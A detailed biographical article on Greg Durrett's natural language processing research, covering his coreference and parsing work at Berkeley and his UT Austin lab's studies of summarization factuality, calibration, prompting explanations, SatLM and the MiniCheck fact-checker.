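# Greg Durrett's career in natural language processing: Berkeley, UT Austin and New York University

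## Education and doctoral research at Berkeley, to 2016

Greg Durrett is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the development of systems that analyse and produce human language. He is an associate professor of computer science and data science at New York University. According to the NYU Center for Data Science's page *Greg Durrett*, his group studies reasoning about knowledge in text and ways to verify the output of text-generating systems.

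Durrett graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in June 2010 with bachelor's degrees in computer science and mathematics and a minor in music. The first publications on his CV are two papers with Una-May O'Reilly on evolutionary algorithms, which search for a good solution by varying and selecting candidates. The National Science Foundation awarded him a Graduate Research Fellowship in April 2010, and he went to the University of California, Berkeley, for a PhD with Dan Klein, who co-authored all the doctoral papers described below. His early work at Berkeley ranged from carrying grammatical knowledge between languages with a bilingual dictionary to transcribing historical documents. From 2013, most of his doctoral work addressed how a program can tell who and what a text is about.

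A mention is a phrase that refers to something, such as a name, a noun phrase or a pronoun. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which mentions in a document refer to the same person or thing. In an example from *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026), "Beethoven", "the German composer" and "he" all refer to one man. When a later mention refers back to an earlier one, the earlier one is its antecedent. People resolve coreference without noticing, using grammar, the flow of the text and knowledge of the world (here, that Beethoven was German and wrote music), and a program needs some substitute for each.

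Such decisions also depend on one another. For example, whether "he" can be Beethoven depends on whether Beethoven is a person. A structured model predicts several connected decisions together instead of one at a time. Durrett's 2013 coreference system worked with surprisingly little structure. His 2014 system added more structure where the 2013 system had failed.

### The 2013 coreference system

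The best English coreference systems of the time were elaborate. The Stanford system, which had won the 2011 CoNLL shared task competition, ran ten passes of hand-written rules over a document. Another, IMS, chained several trained components, each using the previous one's output. In *Easy Victories and Uphill Battles in Coreference Resolution*, Durrett and Klein (2013) wanted to see how well a single pass with very simple information would work.

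Their system begins by collecting candidate mentions: pronouns, most named entities, and the largest noun phrase around each remaining noun. It casts this net wide on purpose, and so it also collects a great many phrases that corefer with nothing. Then, for each mention $i$, the model chooses a value $a_i$, which is either one of the $i-1$ earlier mentions or NEW, meaning that the mention starts a group of its own. Pascal Denis and Jason Baldridge had used this scheme, known as mention ranking, in 2008. The probability of a full set of choices $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ for a document $x$ is

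$$P(a \mid x) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w^\top f(i, a_i, x)\right)$$

Here $f$ is a very long list of yes-or-no facts about a choice, and $w$ holds one learned weight for each fact, so $w^\top f$ adds up the weights of the facts that are true. The exponential makes every total positive, and $\propto$ means that the results must be rescaled to sum to one. This is a log-linear model. Because the total contains one term per mention, the trained system can choose the best option for each mention independently, and these links determine the groups.

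Durrett and Klein illustrate the scheme with the sentence opening "Voters agree when they are given a chance to decide if they", which contains four mentions.

| Mention | Correct choice | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voters | NEW | none |
| 2. they | 1 | NEW (false new) |
| 3. chance | NEW | 1 or 2 (false anaphor) |
| 4. they | 1 or 2 | 3 (wrong link), NEW (false new) |

With one option for the first mention, two for the second, and so on, there are 24 possible sets of choices. Training runs into a difficulty here, since human annotators mark only the group {Voters, they, they}. They do not record whether the last "they" refers back to "Voters" or to the other "they". Two of the 24 sets agree with the annotation, and Durrett and Klein decline to pick between them. They train the model to raise the sum of their probabilities:

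$$\ell(w) = \sum_{k} \log \sum_{a \in A(C_k^*)} P'(a \mid x_k)$$

where $C_k^*$ is the annotated grouping of document $k$ and $A(C_k^*)$ is the set of all choices consistent with it. (The full objective also has a term that discourages large weights.)

The prime on $P'$ marks an adjustment for the kind of error. A false anaphor, which links a mention that should be NEW, has a weight of 0.1. A false new, which starts a group for a mention that has an antecedent, has a weight of 3.0, and a wrong link has a weight of 1.0. Training multiplies the probability of each wrong choice by the exponential of its weight before the rescaling. For the first "they", this multiplies the probability of the wrong answer NEW by $e^{3}$, or about 20, so the model must learn to prefer "Voters" by a wide margin. Linking "chance" to "Voters" is multiplied by only about 1.1. The weights are uneven because the system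 considers many candidate mentions, most of which really are NEW, and without this correction the model would link too little.

The features in $f$ are shallow: the first and last words of a mention, its head (the main noun), the words on either side, its length, the distance between two mentions, and whether their heads or full strings match. The system also combines each feature with the type of mention or, for pronouns, with the pronoun itself. The basic version has 418,704 features. None of them encodes the rule that "they" is plural, but the learned weights on combinations with "they" have the same effect, which is the kind of "easy victory" the paper's title refers to. When Durrett and Klein replaced the pronoun-specific combinations with hand-written rules for person, number, gender and animacy, the score on the development set (data for testing a system while building it) fell from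 60.06 to 59.45. Adding hand-written rules to the full set of shallow features gave a score of 60.14, which was not a significant gain over 60.06.

Those scores are an average of three measures. Porada (2025) explains in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that MUC counts links, B-cubed works mention by mention, and CEAF compares whole entities. For instance, two links join three mentions of the same entity, so a system that joins only two of the mentions has a MUC recall of one half. Porada also points out that researchers dispute averaging the three measures and that the practice has no empirical basis. That matters little for the 2013 result, because the system was ahead on all three. With a few more features, its average on the CoNLL 2011 test set was 60.13, against 56.65 for the Stanford system and 58.26 for IMS. The paper was a finalist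 for best paper that October at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.

### What shallow features could not do

The other half of the title refers to meaning. On the development set, the system correctly resolved 72.0% of pronouns that had an antecedent and 75.5% of names and noun phrases whose head word had already headed an earlier mention. It correctly resolved 7.9% of those whose head word was new, as when a text gives a firm's name and then calls it "the company".

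Durrett and Klein tried to fix this by adding semantic information that other researchers had used: synonyms and broader terms from WordNet (a lexical database), statistics on number and gender, entity types, and clusters of words that behave alike in news text. The 7.9% accuracy rose to 12.2%, but accuracy on most other kinds of mention fell, and the overall score rose only from 60.06 to 60.42. Even part of that small gain was suspect, because accuracy improved by a similar margin on pronouns that corefer with nothing, which the new features were not meant to help.

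Then they ran the same comparison with the correct mentions supplied in advance. The features raised accuracy on noun phrases with new heads from 28.0% to 37.9%, and the overall score from 75.08 to 76.68. The improvement was much larger than in the earlier comparison, even though there was less room for it.

The base rates explain this. Across the data, the system's candidate phrases outnumber those that annotators marked as coreferent by about five to one, and the imbalance is far worse for phrases with a new head word. The development set had about 18,100 such candidates that belonged to no group, 2,100 that opened one, and only 900 with an antecedent, so the odds were roughly 22 to 1 against a link before any semantic evidence was considered. If a semantic cue raises the odds of a link fivefold, they are still more than 4 to 1 against, and NEW remains the right guess. Supplying the correct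 mentions removes the 18,100, which lowers the starting odds to a little over 2 to 1 against, and the same cue is then enough to reverse the decision. Weak semantic evidence was useful in both settings, but in the realistic one a system needed much stronger evidence to make a link.

### The joint model of 2014

Wikipedia was one source of stronger evidence. Entity linking matches a mention to its entry in a knowledge base such as Wikipedia, and the right article gives a system a good deal of information about the entity. *A Joint Model for Entity Analysis* (Durrett and Klein, 2014) combined entity linking with coreference and entity typing, which labels a mention as a person, an organization and so on.

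Two of their examples show why they wanted to perform all three tasks at once. In a report on revenues at "Dell", the name alone could mean the firm or its founder, Michael Dell. The report continues with "The company", which has no other plausible antecedent, so coreference settles that Dell is an organization and which Wikipedia article is the right one. In the other example, the Wikipedia article helps resolve coreference. Donald Layton takes the helm of Freddie Mac, which looks like a man's name, and the word "his" follows. The article on Freddie Mac shows that it is an organization, so "his" must refer to Layton. A pipeline that performs the tasks in a fixed order will get one of these cases wrong, whatever the order.

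For every mention the joint model predicts an antecedent $a_i$, a type $t_i$ and a Wikipedia article $e_i$. There is also a hidden variable $q_i$, the query that the system uses to look the mention up. It is there because nobody on Wikipedia had ever made a hyperlink of the words "Chief Executive Michael Dell", while "Michael Dell" leads to the man and "Dell" to the firm. The model has the same log-linear form as before, summed over the possible queries:

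$$p(a, t, e \mid x) \propto \sum_{q} \exp\left(\theta^\top f(a, t, e, q, x)\right)$$

The features are grouped into factors, each of which involves only a few variables. Some factors cover a single task, and those for coreference reuse the 2013 features. The new factors connect two tasks. One, between typing and linking, compares the proposed type with the article's categories, infobox and opening sentence. Another, between coreference and typing, applies only if the model links mention $i$ to mention $j$, and scores how compatible their types are and how well each mention's type fits the other's head word. A third checks whether the Wikipedia articles for two linked mentions are the same or have hyperlinks in common. The factors raise or lower scores but never rule out a combination entirely.

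The drawback is that the system can no longer resolve each mention separately, and exact calculation becomes infeasible. Durrett and Klein used belief propagation, an approximate method that repeatedly updates the probabilities of connected variables based on one another. To keep it fast, they first ran a simple coreference model to discard over 90% of the possible links. After this step, 98% of mentions still had a correct link.

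They compared the joint model with three separate ones on two annotated collections, ACE 2005 and OntoNotes. The test-set scores were these:

| Task | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, ACE | 76.16 | 76.35 |
| Entity typing, ACE | 82.35 | 85.60 |
| Entity linking, ACE | 74.71 | 76.78 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 61.23 | 61.71 |
| Named entity recognition, OntoNotes | 82.64 | 84.04 |

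The joint model only partly overcame the 2013 failure. Reliable types let it link phrases with different head words more readily, which the cruder semantic features had not done, and on OntoNotes it slightly beat the best published coreference result of 61.63. But on ACE, coreference improved by only a fifth of a point, while typing and linking improved by two or three points. Durrett and Klein attribute the small coreference gain partly to the annotation. The ACE annotators had linked a phrase like "the company" to the general Wikipedia article on companies instead of the article on Dell, which says little about which company the text means.

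In another experiment, they withheld the correct Wikipedia links during training. Linking accuracy fell sharply, but coreference and typing did as well as before or slightly better, probably because a wrong article often carries the right kind of information. For example, an article about a different Donald Layton can still help identify the name as a person's.

Neural systems soon overtook systems built on hand-designed features like these. In *Closing the Gap at CRAC 2026*, Bourgois, Seminck and Poibeau (2026) trace the progression from end-to-end neural networks in 2017, through pretrained text encoders such as BERT, to large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. The 2017 system, described by Lee, He and colleagues (2017) in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, did not need a parser or a hand-built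 mention detector, though its training objective still summed over all the correct antecedents. Specialized systems still outperformed LLMs in the 2026 shared task that Novák and colleagues describe.

### Parsing and summarization

By 2015, Durrett had begun to use neural networks himself, inside a structured model. *Neural CRF Parsing* (Durrett and Klein, 2015) deals with the task of working out the grammatical tree of a sentence. Its parser scores a tree by adding up the scores of its grammar rules, each taken together with its position (say, a noun phrase that runs from one word to another and splits in two at a third). Earlier parsers of this type computed those scores from hand-designed features. Durrett and Klein added a small neural network that takes as input the twelve words around the start, end and split point. Each score still applies to one rule in one position, so the standard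 exact search for the best tree still works.

On the development data, the neural scores alone gave 90.44 F1, a measure that balances precision and recall, and the hand-designed features alone gave 90.13. Combining them gave 91.34, so each must have captured something the other missed. The combined parser scored 91.1 on the test section of the Penn Treebank, the standard collection of parsed English sentences. This equalled the best single parsers trained only on the treebank, although Durrett and Klein also used word representations learned from other text. Across nine more languages, the parser averaged 85.08, nearly two points above the best earlier single parser. A Facebook Fellowship in natural language processing, which Durrett received in 2014, helped pay for this work.

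The last of Durrett's Berkeley projects applied coreference to summarization, the kind of task that would occupy much of his early career in Texas. Durrett, Berg-Kirkpatrick and Klein (2016), in *Learning-Based Single-Document Summarization with Compression and Anaphoricity Constraints*, built a system that summarizes a news article by selecting sentences and parts of sentences from it. Cutting text this way can separate pronouns from the names they refer to. If the summary keeps a clause about what "it" did but drops the one that named Kellogg, the reader can't tell what "it" means. Without safeguards, about 60% of the system's summaries had at least one such pronoun.

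Their remedy depends on the coreference system's confidence. If the system gives one antecedent a probability above 0.8, the summarizer may replace the pronoun with the name. Below that, a replacement could put a false statement into the summary, so the summarizer keeps the passages that contain the likely antecedents, provided their probabilities add up to at least 0.6. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that the system is right about as often as its confidence implies, and earlier research by others had found that they were.

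The safeguards reduced the number of unclear pronouns per summary from 0.44 to 0.36 with little loss of content. The score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, fell from 42.5 to 42.2. Using the article's opening sentences as the summary gave only 0.28 unclear pronouns, but the ROUGE-1 score was just 28.6. However, the people who counted unclear pronouns never saw the original article, so they would not have noticed if a pronoun had been replaced with the wrong company's name.

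Durrett completed his PhD in August 2016. His dissertation, *Identifying and Resolving Entities in Text*, covers the coreference system, the joint model and the summarizer, and argues that NLP components do better when they share information. He had made a broader version of this argument that March in a talk at Princeton University, *Data-Driven Text Analysis with Joint Models*. According to the abstract, linguistics supplies the structure of a model and then "the data injects knowledge" into it.

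## First years at UT Austin and the lab's early doctoral students, 2016–2022

From June 2016 to June 2017, before he began teaching, Durrett was a senior research scientist at Semantic Machines, a Berkeley company that built conversational software. His CV also lists an April 2016 talk at the University of Texas at Austin and a place on the admissions committee there for 2016–17. He became an assistant professor of computer science at UT in September 2017 and founded the TAUR Lab, short for Text Analysis, Understanding, and Reasoning. His first course there was on structured models for NLP.

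The lab's early plans also continued his doctoral work. In *NSF Retrospective*, Durrett (2022) looks back on a grant proposal he wrote in late 2017, about ten months before BERT appeared. He wanted programs to answer questions, resolve coreference and solve mathematical word problems through explicit chains of small inferences. For example, to connect "Palau" with a later mention of "the land", a system would look up Palau on Wikipedia, find that it is a country, and use WordNet to link "country" to "land".

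By Durrett's account, the lab largely met its goals for question answering, but its work on the other two tasks did not go as planned. Yasumasa Onoe, one of the first doctoral students, showed that entity types help with entity linking, but the lab did little on coreference, which Durrett had come to see as a mixture of trivial cases and relations too narrow to capture much of interest. Eight months of work on word problems produced almost nothing. Meanwhile, pretrained models became so good at processing and generating text that, in Durrett's judgement, intermediate structures lost nearly all their value as inputs. He thought they could still be useful for labelling a model's output, and cited the work of his student Tanya Goyal as an example.

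### Checking a summary one dependency at a time

Durrett's Berkeley summarizer had built summaries from sentences taken from the article. The neural summarizers of 2020 wrote new sentences, which were fluent but sometimes false. This raised the problem of factuality, which is whether the source document or other evidence supports what a model writes. Existing checkers often used textual entailment models, which judge whether one whole sentence follows from another. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) introduced a model that checks each dependency in the summary separately. A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a verb and its subject, and the model decides whether the source supports the relation that the link expresses.

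Suppose an article reports that a consumer watchdog has taken Apple to court, and the summary reads "Apple has taken the watchdog to court". Every word of the summary is in the article, so a measure of word overlap would find nothing wrong. The dependencies show the mistake:

| Dependency | What it expresses | Supported by the article? |
|---|---|---|
| taken – Apple | Apple brought the case | no |
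| taken – watchdog | the case is against the watchdog | no |
| taken – court | the dispute went to court | yes |

The score for a whole output $h$, given the input $x$, is the average over its set of dependencies $d(h)$:

$$F(h, x) = \frac{1}{|d(h)|} \sum_{a \in d(h)} F_a(a, x)$$

where $F_a$ is the model's probability that the source supports dependency $a$. If the three probabilities here were 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the sentence would score about 0.37. Strictly speaking, one unsupported dependency is enough to make a sentence false, but Goyal and Durrett found that taking the lowest probability gave unstable results. The average has a cost, since a single error in a long sentence barely lowers it.

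Labelling dependencies by hand requires annotators who understand grammar, so the researchers generated the training labels automatically. They started from sentences with a known good paraphrase and used a paraphrasing model to produce ten more versions of each. They counted a dependency as supported if it appeared in the original or the good paraphrase, and as unsupported if it appeared only in the lowest-ranked versions. On 100 sentence pairs they labelled themselves, the automatic labels matched theirs 82% of the time.

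The main test used 373 news sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary. The dependency model scored the correct summary higher in 83.6% of cases, close to the human figure of 83.9% and slightly above the best whole-sentence model's 82.0%. In a fairer comparison, with both kinds of model trained on the same paraphrase data, the dependency model reached 83.6% and the whole-sentence model 73.9%. The method also shows where the error is, but it cannot detect omissions. If the source is "In the morning, he goes jogging", the output "In the morning" gets a high score.

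Other researchers were training models to detect factual errors in summaries using artificial errors, made by swapping names or numbers or inserting a "not". In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared these with the errors that summarization models actually make. They examined 100 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, generated by BART, a leading model at the time, and found that 60% of the errors introduced information that was not in the article. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had fewer errors, and most of those misstated something in the article. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in a hospital after a trip there.

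The artificial errors matched neither pattern, and checkers trained on them did badly on real summaries. Training on errors that people had marked word by word worked better. Goyal and Durrett then ran their best checker on the BBC training data, whose reference summaries often contain unsupported claims. They trained a more factual summarizer by taking the flagged words into account.

### GPT-3 and the news

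A year later, the lab's own checker turned out to be a poor fit for a new kind of summarizer. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) compared three systems in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. BRIO, the previous state of the art, was trained on large collections of articles paired with reference summaries. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization. The third, text-davinci-002, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that received only the article and an instruction to summarize it in a given number of sentences.

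The researchers collected 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring and early summer of 2022, because GPT-3 might have seen older test articles in training. Three people read the summaries of each article and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. They received no definition of quality, only the advice to go by what they would like to see when browsing the web. The majority votes came out as follows:

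| System | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 57% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 30% | 29% |

GPT-3 clearly won, even though the researchers had replaced the worst of BRIO's BBC summaries by hand. Individual preferences still varied widely, and the three readers unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

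On standard test sets, however, GPT-3 scored lower than BRIO on ROUGE-L, an automatic metric related to the word-overlap measure used for Durrett's Berkeley summarizer. The scores were 24.7 against 31.4 on CNN articles and 20.6 against 41.0 on the BBC set. That is understandable, since ROUGE rewards similarity to reference summaries and BRIO had learned to imitate them. But automatic metrics that use only the source article failed too. Goyal and Durrett's dependency model gave GPT-3 a lower factuality score than BRIO on CNN articles (0.67 against 0.76), although the researchers rarely found a factual error when they read GPT-3's summaries. On the BBC set, the model scored GPT-3 well above BRIO.

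Goyal and colleagues noticed that scores tended to fall as a summary departed further from the article's wording. They also pointed out that developers had built and tested these checkers on the output of older systems, which made different mistakes. Goyal and Durrett had found much the same problem with artificial errors in 2021.

GPT-3 is now obsolete, but prompting a general-purpose model has become a common way to summarize text. The lab later built MiniCheck, a checker for LLM output. Goyal completed her PhD in 2023 with a dissertation on evaluating summaries in fine detail. After a postdoctoral position at Princeton, she became an assistant professor at Cornell. She continued to publish with Durrett, and their papers include a study of answer length in models trained on human preferences.

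### How much a model's confidence is worth

A factuality checker judges a model's output from outside. Another approach is to use the model's own confidence, which is informative only if the model is calibrated, as the coreference system behind the Berkeley summarizer had to be. Of 100 answers given with 70% confidence, about 70 should then be correct. Shrey Desai, then an undergraduate, studied the calibration of pretrained models with Durrett. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, used a standard measure called expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into bins, ten in this study, and computes

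$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{b_k}{n} \left| \text{acc}(k) - \text{conf}(k) \right|$$

where bin $k$ holds $b_k$ predictions with accuracy $\text{acc}(k)$ and average confidence $\text{conf}(k)$. Suppose there are only two occupied bins. In one, 60 predictions have an average confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time. In the other, 40 predictions have a confidence of 70% and are right 75% of the time. The error is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

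Desai and Durrett tested BERT and its successor RoBERTa on three tasks: judging entailment, recognizing paraphrases and choosing the likeliest continuation of a description. On data like their training data, both models had calibration errors between 1.8 and 2.7 points. They did worse on unfamiliar data. On a set designed to be hard for pretrained models, RoBERTa's accuracy at choosing continuations fell from 82% to 42%, and its calibration error rose from 1.8 to 11.9 points. Two older models without pretraining had larger calibration errors on that set, 19.6 and 40.4 points, although one of them was slightly better calibrated than RoBERTa on paraphrases from Twitter.

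They also tried two corrections, temperature scaling and label smoothing. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, and a constant above one makes the model less confident. This reduced RoBERTa's error to below 0.9 on all the familiar data. Label smoothing trains the model to give the right answer 90% of the probability instead of all of it. This reduced the error on the hard continuation set from 11.9 to 2.1 but raised it on familiar continuations from 1.8 to 8.8, so a developer has to know what kind of data to expect before choosing a correction.

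These models picked from a few fixed answers, each with its own probability. An LLM that writes free text can word the same answer in many ways, and an agent takes a series of actions, so there is often no single probability to compare with the outcome. Durrett's group has since begun working on calibration for agents.

### Explanations that sound right

Xi Ye's doctoral work brought together factuality and calibration. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern without further training. Early in 2022, other researchers reported large gains in arithmetic when the examples included a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning written out before the answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested whether explanations helped as much with reasoning about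 a text.

They used three sets of 250 questions. One was synthetic, with short facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and a question about who hangs out with a student. AdvHotpot required combining facts from two paragraphs while ignoring misleading ones, and e-SNLI involved deciding whether one sentence followed from another. The table gives accuracy for two OpenAI models, first with plain examples and then with an explanation before each answer.

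| Questions | InstructGPT, plain | InstructGPT, explained | text-davinci-002, plain | text-davinci-002, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 54.8 | 58.5 | 72.0 | 86.9 |
| AdvHotpot | 53.2 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 82.4 |
| e-SNLI | 56.8 | 41.8 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Explanations modestly improved InstructGPT's performance on two datasets but sharply reduced it on the third, where putting the explanation after the answer worked better (59.4). OPT and the original GPT-3 gained little overall. Only text-davinci-002 improved clearly on all three datasets, and OpenAI had not published what made it different.

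Ye and Durrett then checked whether the explanations were factual, meaning that the text supported them, and consistent, meaning that the model's answers followed from them. When InstructGPT answered the synthetic questions first and explained afterwards, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. In an AdvHotpot example, the model correctly identified a manga artist's best-known series but gave its chapter count as 64, which was the count for a different series in a misleading paragraph. The answer followed from the explanation, so a user would have had to check the text to notice the error.

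False explanations were useful as a warning, because they tended to come with wrong answers. On the synthetic questions, a program could check each explanation by looking for its sentences in the text. Choosing the first of the model's top five candidates that had a factual explanation raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Real text can't be checked this exactly, so for e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett measured how many of an explanation's words came from the source sentence and used that to adjust the model's probabilities. With 128 labelled examples, accuracy reached 68.5%, compared with 65.4% for an adjustment that did not use the explanation's content. They acknowledge that word overlap is a weak sign of truth.

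The accuracy figures come from models built before developers began training LLMs to reason at length. text-davinci-002 was already more reliable than its predecessors, and 91.6% of its explanations on the synthetic set were factual when it explained before answering.

### Leaving the reasoning to a solver

Ye's next project moved much of the reasoning out of the language model. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides problem-solving into three tasks: translating the words into a formal description, planning the steps to a solution, and carrying them out. With a chain of thought, the model does all three. In the "program-aided" methods of the time, the model wrote a Python program and the computer ran it, which prevented arithmetic errors but left the planning to the model. In SatLM, the model only translates the problem into a specification, a list of what the problem states and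 what it asks, and an automated theorem prover called Z3 finds the answer.

One of their examples has the facts $x + y = 3$ and $x - y = 1$, and asks for $x - 2$. To write a Python program for this, the model would have to work out that adding the equations eliminates $y$. A SatLM specification just states the two equations and the question. The solver finds that $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, so the answer is 0. In general, if $\Phi$ is the set of stated facts and $Q$ the quantity in question, an answer $a$ is correct when

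$$\Phi \models Q = a$$

which means that $Q = a$ must hold whenever all the facts do.

The main experiments used OpenAI's code-davinci-002. On school word problems that call for systems of equations, SatLM answered 69.4% correctly, compared with 43.4% for the program-aided method and 46.5% for chain-of-thought prompting. On a broader set of school problems, it scored slightly lower than the program-aided method (71.8% against 72.7%), probably because many of those problems already describe the steps in order. On a set of logic puzzles requiring five-step proofs, it reached 99.7%.

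Ye and colleagues also had the language model solve its own specifications in words instead of using the solver. It reached 54.5% accuracy on the systems of equations, so writing the facts down first accounted for about 8 points of the gain over a chain of thought, and the solver for another 15.

The solver can also detect when a specification contradicts itself or allows several answers, in which case SatLM gives no answer. On the equation problems, SatLM answered 90.0% of the questions and got 77.1% of those right. The program-aided method answered 95.8% and got 45.2% right. The solver can only guarantee that an answer follows from the specification, and SatLM still gave wrong answers to 20.6% of the problems without warning. Since the solver does not make mistakes, the model must have mistranslated those problems.

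Leading models now solve school problems like these without a solver, so the gains in accuracy apply to the models of 2023. The guarantee doesn't depend on which model writes the specification. Ye finished his PhD in 2024 and, like Goyal, went to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Alberta, as is Jocelyn (Qiaochu) Chen, SatLM's second author, according to Durrett's list of former students.

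### Colleagues and teaching

Chen's main supervisor was Isil Dillig, who also co-authored SatLM. Dillig and Durrett worked together on program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. One of their projects with Ye and Chen produced regular expressions (patterns for searching text) from an English description and examples. They also worked with Jiayi Wei, another student they shared, on inferring the types of variables in code.

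Durrett's work with the linguist Junyi Jessy Li, a co-author of the GPT-3 study, was mostly about discourse, or how the sentences of a text are connected. With Wei-Jen Ko, they studied the questions that curious readers ask while reading an article, and later used such questions to describe how one sentence relates to another. Durrett and Katrin Erk, who worked on semantics, supervised Su Wang. The three studied how a program can determine whether an event is plausible and how it can separate stories that have been mixed together.

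Durrett worked with Eunsol Choi on question answering and knowledge. In a 2021 paper with Jifan Chen, they tested whether entailment models could verify a system's answers, and in a 2022 paper with Onoe, they examined what language models know about unseen entities. Choi and Durrett co-supervised Chen and Onoe.

Several of these students also helped with his teaching. In 2021, Durrett published a set of six programming assignments for NLP courses with Jifan Chen, Desai, Goyal, Lucas Kabela, Onoe and Jiacheng Xu. His course materials also include more than 100 video lectures. According to his CV, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Princeton and ETH Zurich are among the universities that have used some of these materials. From January 2021, he taught an NLP course in UT's online master's program in addition to his normal teaching load. The course had 800 students in the fall of 2024.

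### The NSF CAREER award

In March 2022, the National Science Foundation gave Durrett a CAREER award, its grant for early-career faculty who show promise in both research and education (Cotton, 2022, *Professors Greg Durrett and Yuke Zhu Awarded NSF CAREER Awards*). The project, "Flexible and Robust Reasoning in Natural Language", runs from July 2022 to June 2027.

Durrett made the case for this kind of reasoning in a talk that April. According to the abstract, NYU's *Why natural language is the right vehicle for complex reasoning* (2022), models trained to answer questions often take shortcuts where several steps of reasoning seem necessary, and he proposed carrying out those steps in ordinary sentences. FindGrants, a grant listing site, reproduces a CAREER abstract that does not name the investigator but closely matches Durrett's project. It describes a two-part system for question answering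 and fact-checking. A deduction module takes two statements and generates a third that follows from them, repeating this to build a chain, and a verifier then checks whether the last statement supports the original claim or answer. The abstract identifies training data as a central difficulty, which the project would address with a mix of synthetic examples and human annotation.

Kaj Bostrom and Zayne Sprague published two papers on this kind of deduction with Durrett and Swarat Chaudhuri in 2022. The award also helped pay for Ye's study of explanations and for SatLM, which uses formal logic instead of sentences for deduction.

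## Research on large language models at UT Austin, 2022–2025

From 2022, LLMs took up more and more of the lab's work. Besides the CAREER award, Durrett had a grant from June 2022 to May 2025 from Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. The grant was classed as AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The project was about using people's edits and explanations to generate long texts rich in knowledge, and Durrett names Eunsol Choi and the UT computer scientist Ray Mooney as his partners on it. Both grants helped pay for the studies described below.

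### A small model for checking large ones

An LLM's answer can contain dozens of facts. Machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, for example, contained 26 to 41 each, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements. A second LLM can make them, but that may cost ten times as much as writing the answer. Liyan Tang, who had worked in the lab as an undergraduate and stayed at UT for a PhD, led the development of a cheaper checker. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes a model with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny compared with LLMs.

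The checker $M$ reads a document and a sentence, and returns 1 if the document supports the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. When there are several documents $D_1, D_2, \dots$, one that supports the sentence $c$ is enough:

$$\text{supported}(c) = \max_j M(D_j, c)$$

One of the paper's examples shows why this is difficult. In a discussion about airlines, one speaker expects the airlines to say that weather and labor problems are beyond their control. Another accepts that excuse for weather but not for labor. A sentence in an LLM's summary states that airlines blame both and that "experts disagree". It contains four facts, one of which is wrong because nobody disputed the point about weather. To catch the error, a checker has to consider each fact separately and combine what the two speakers said.

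Existing training data had few cases like this, so Tang and colleagues generated their own. In their first method, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together. If the fact were that a bridge is older than a tunnel, one sentence could give the bridge's opening date and the other the tunnel's. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and so supports the claim. To get a document that does not support the claim, GPT-4 writes a new version without one of the sentences, and the researchers keep it only if a further check finds that the fact no longer follows.

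They also recombine the facts into shorter claims. A claim with facts A and B yields three: A alone, B alone, and both together. A document that lacks half the evidence for A still supports B, but it doesn't support A or the combined claim. The same document therefore appears in training as supporting one claim and not supporting others, so the model can't succeed by judging whether a claim and a document are broadly similar.

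The second method starts from real documents, which are more varied. GPT-4 summarizes a passage in one sentence, and the researchers delete the passage's sentences one at a time to see which facts in the summary are no longer supported. The two methods produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, choosing ones that earlier models got wrong.

For testing, they combined ten datasets with human labels into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact, which covers summaries of news and conversations, answers from search engines, and sentences from Wikipedia. The measure is balanced accuracy:

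$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the second is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepted everything would score 50%, no matter how few errors the data contained. The table gives results for the best MiniCheck model and some competitors, with the cost of running each on about 13,000 test examples.

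| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| Goyal and Durrett's 2021 checker | 64.9% | $0.26 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. It also beat AlignScore, the best earlier specialized checker, which was trained on 4.7 million examples. But MiniCheck and GPT-4 both still made many mistakes. No system scored above 60% on answers to questions written by experts in various fields, and on Wikipedia claims GPT-4 scored 80.4% to MiniCheck's 72.2%.

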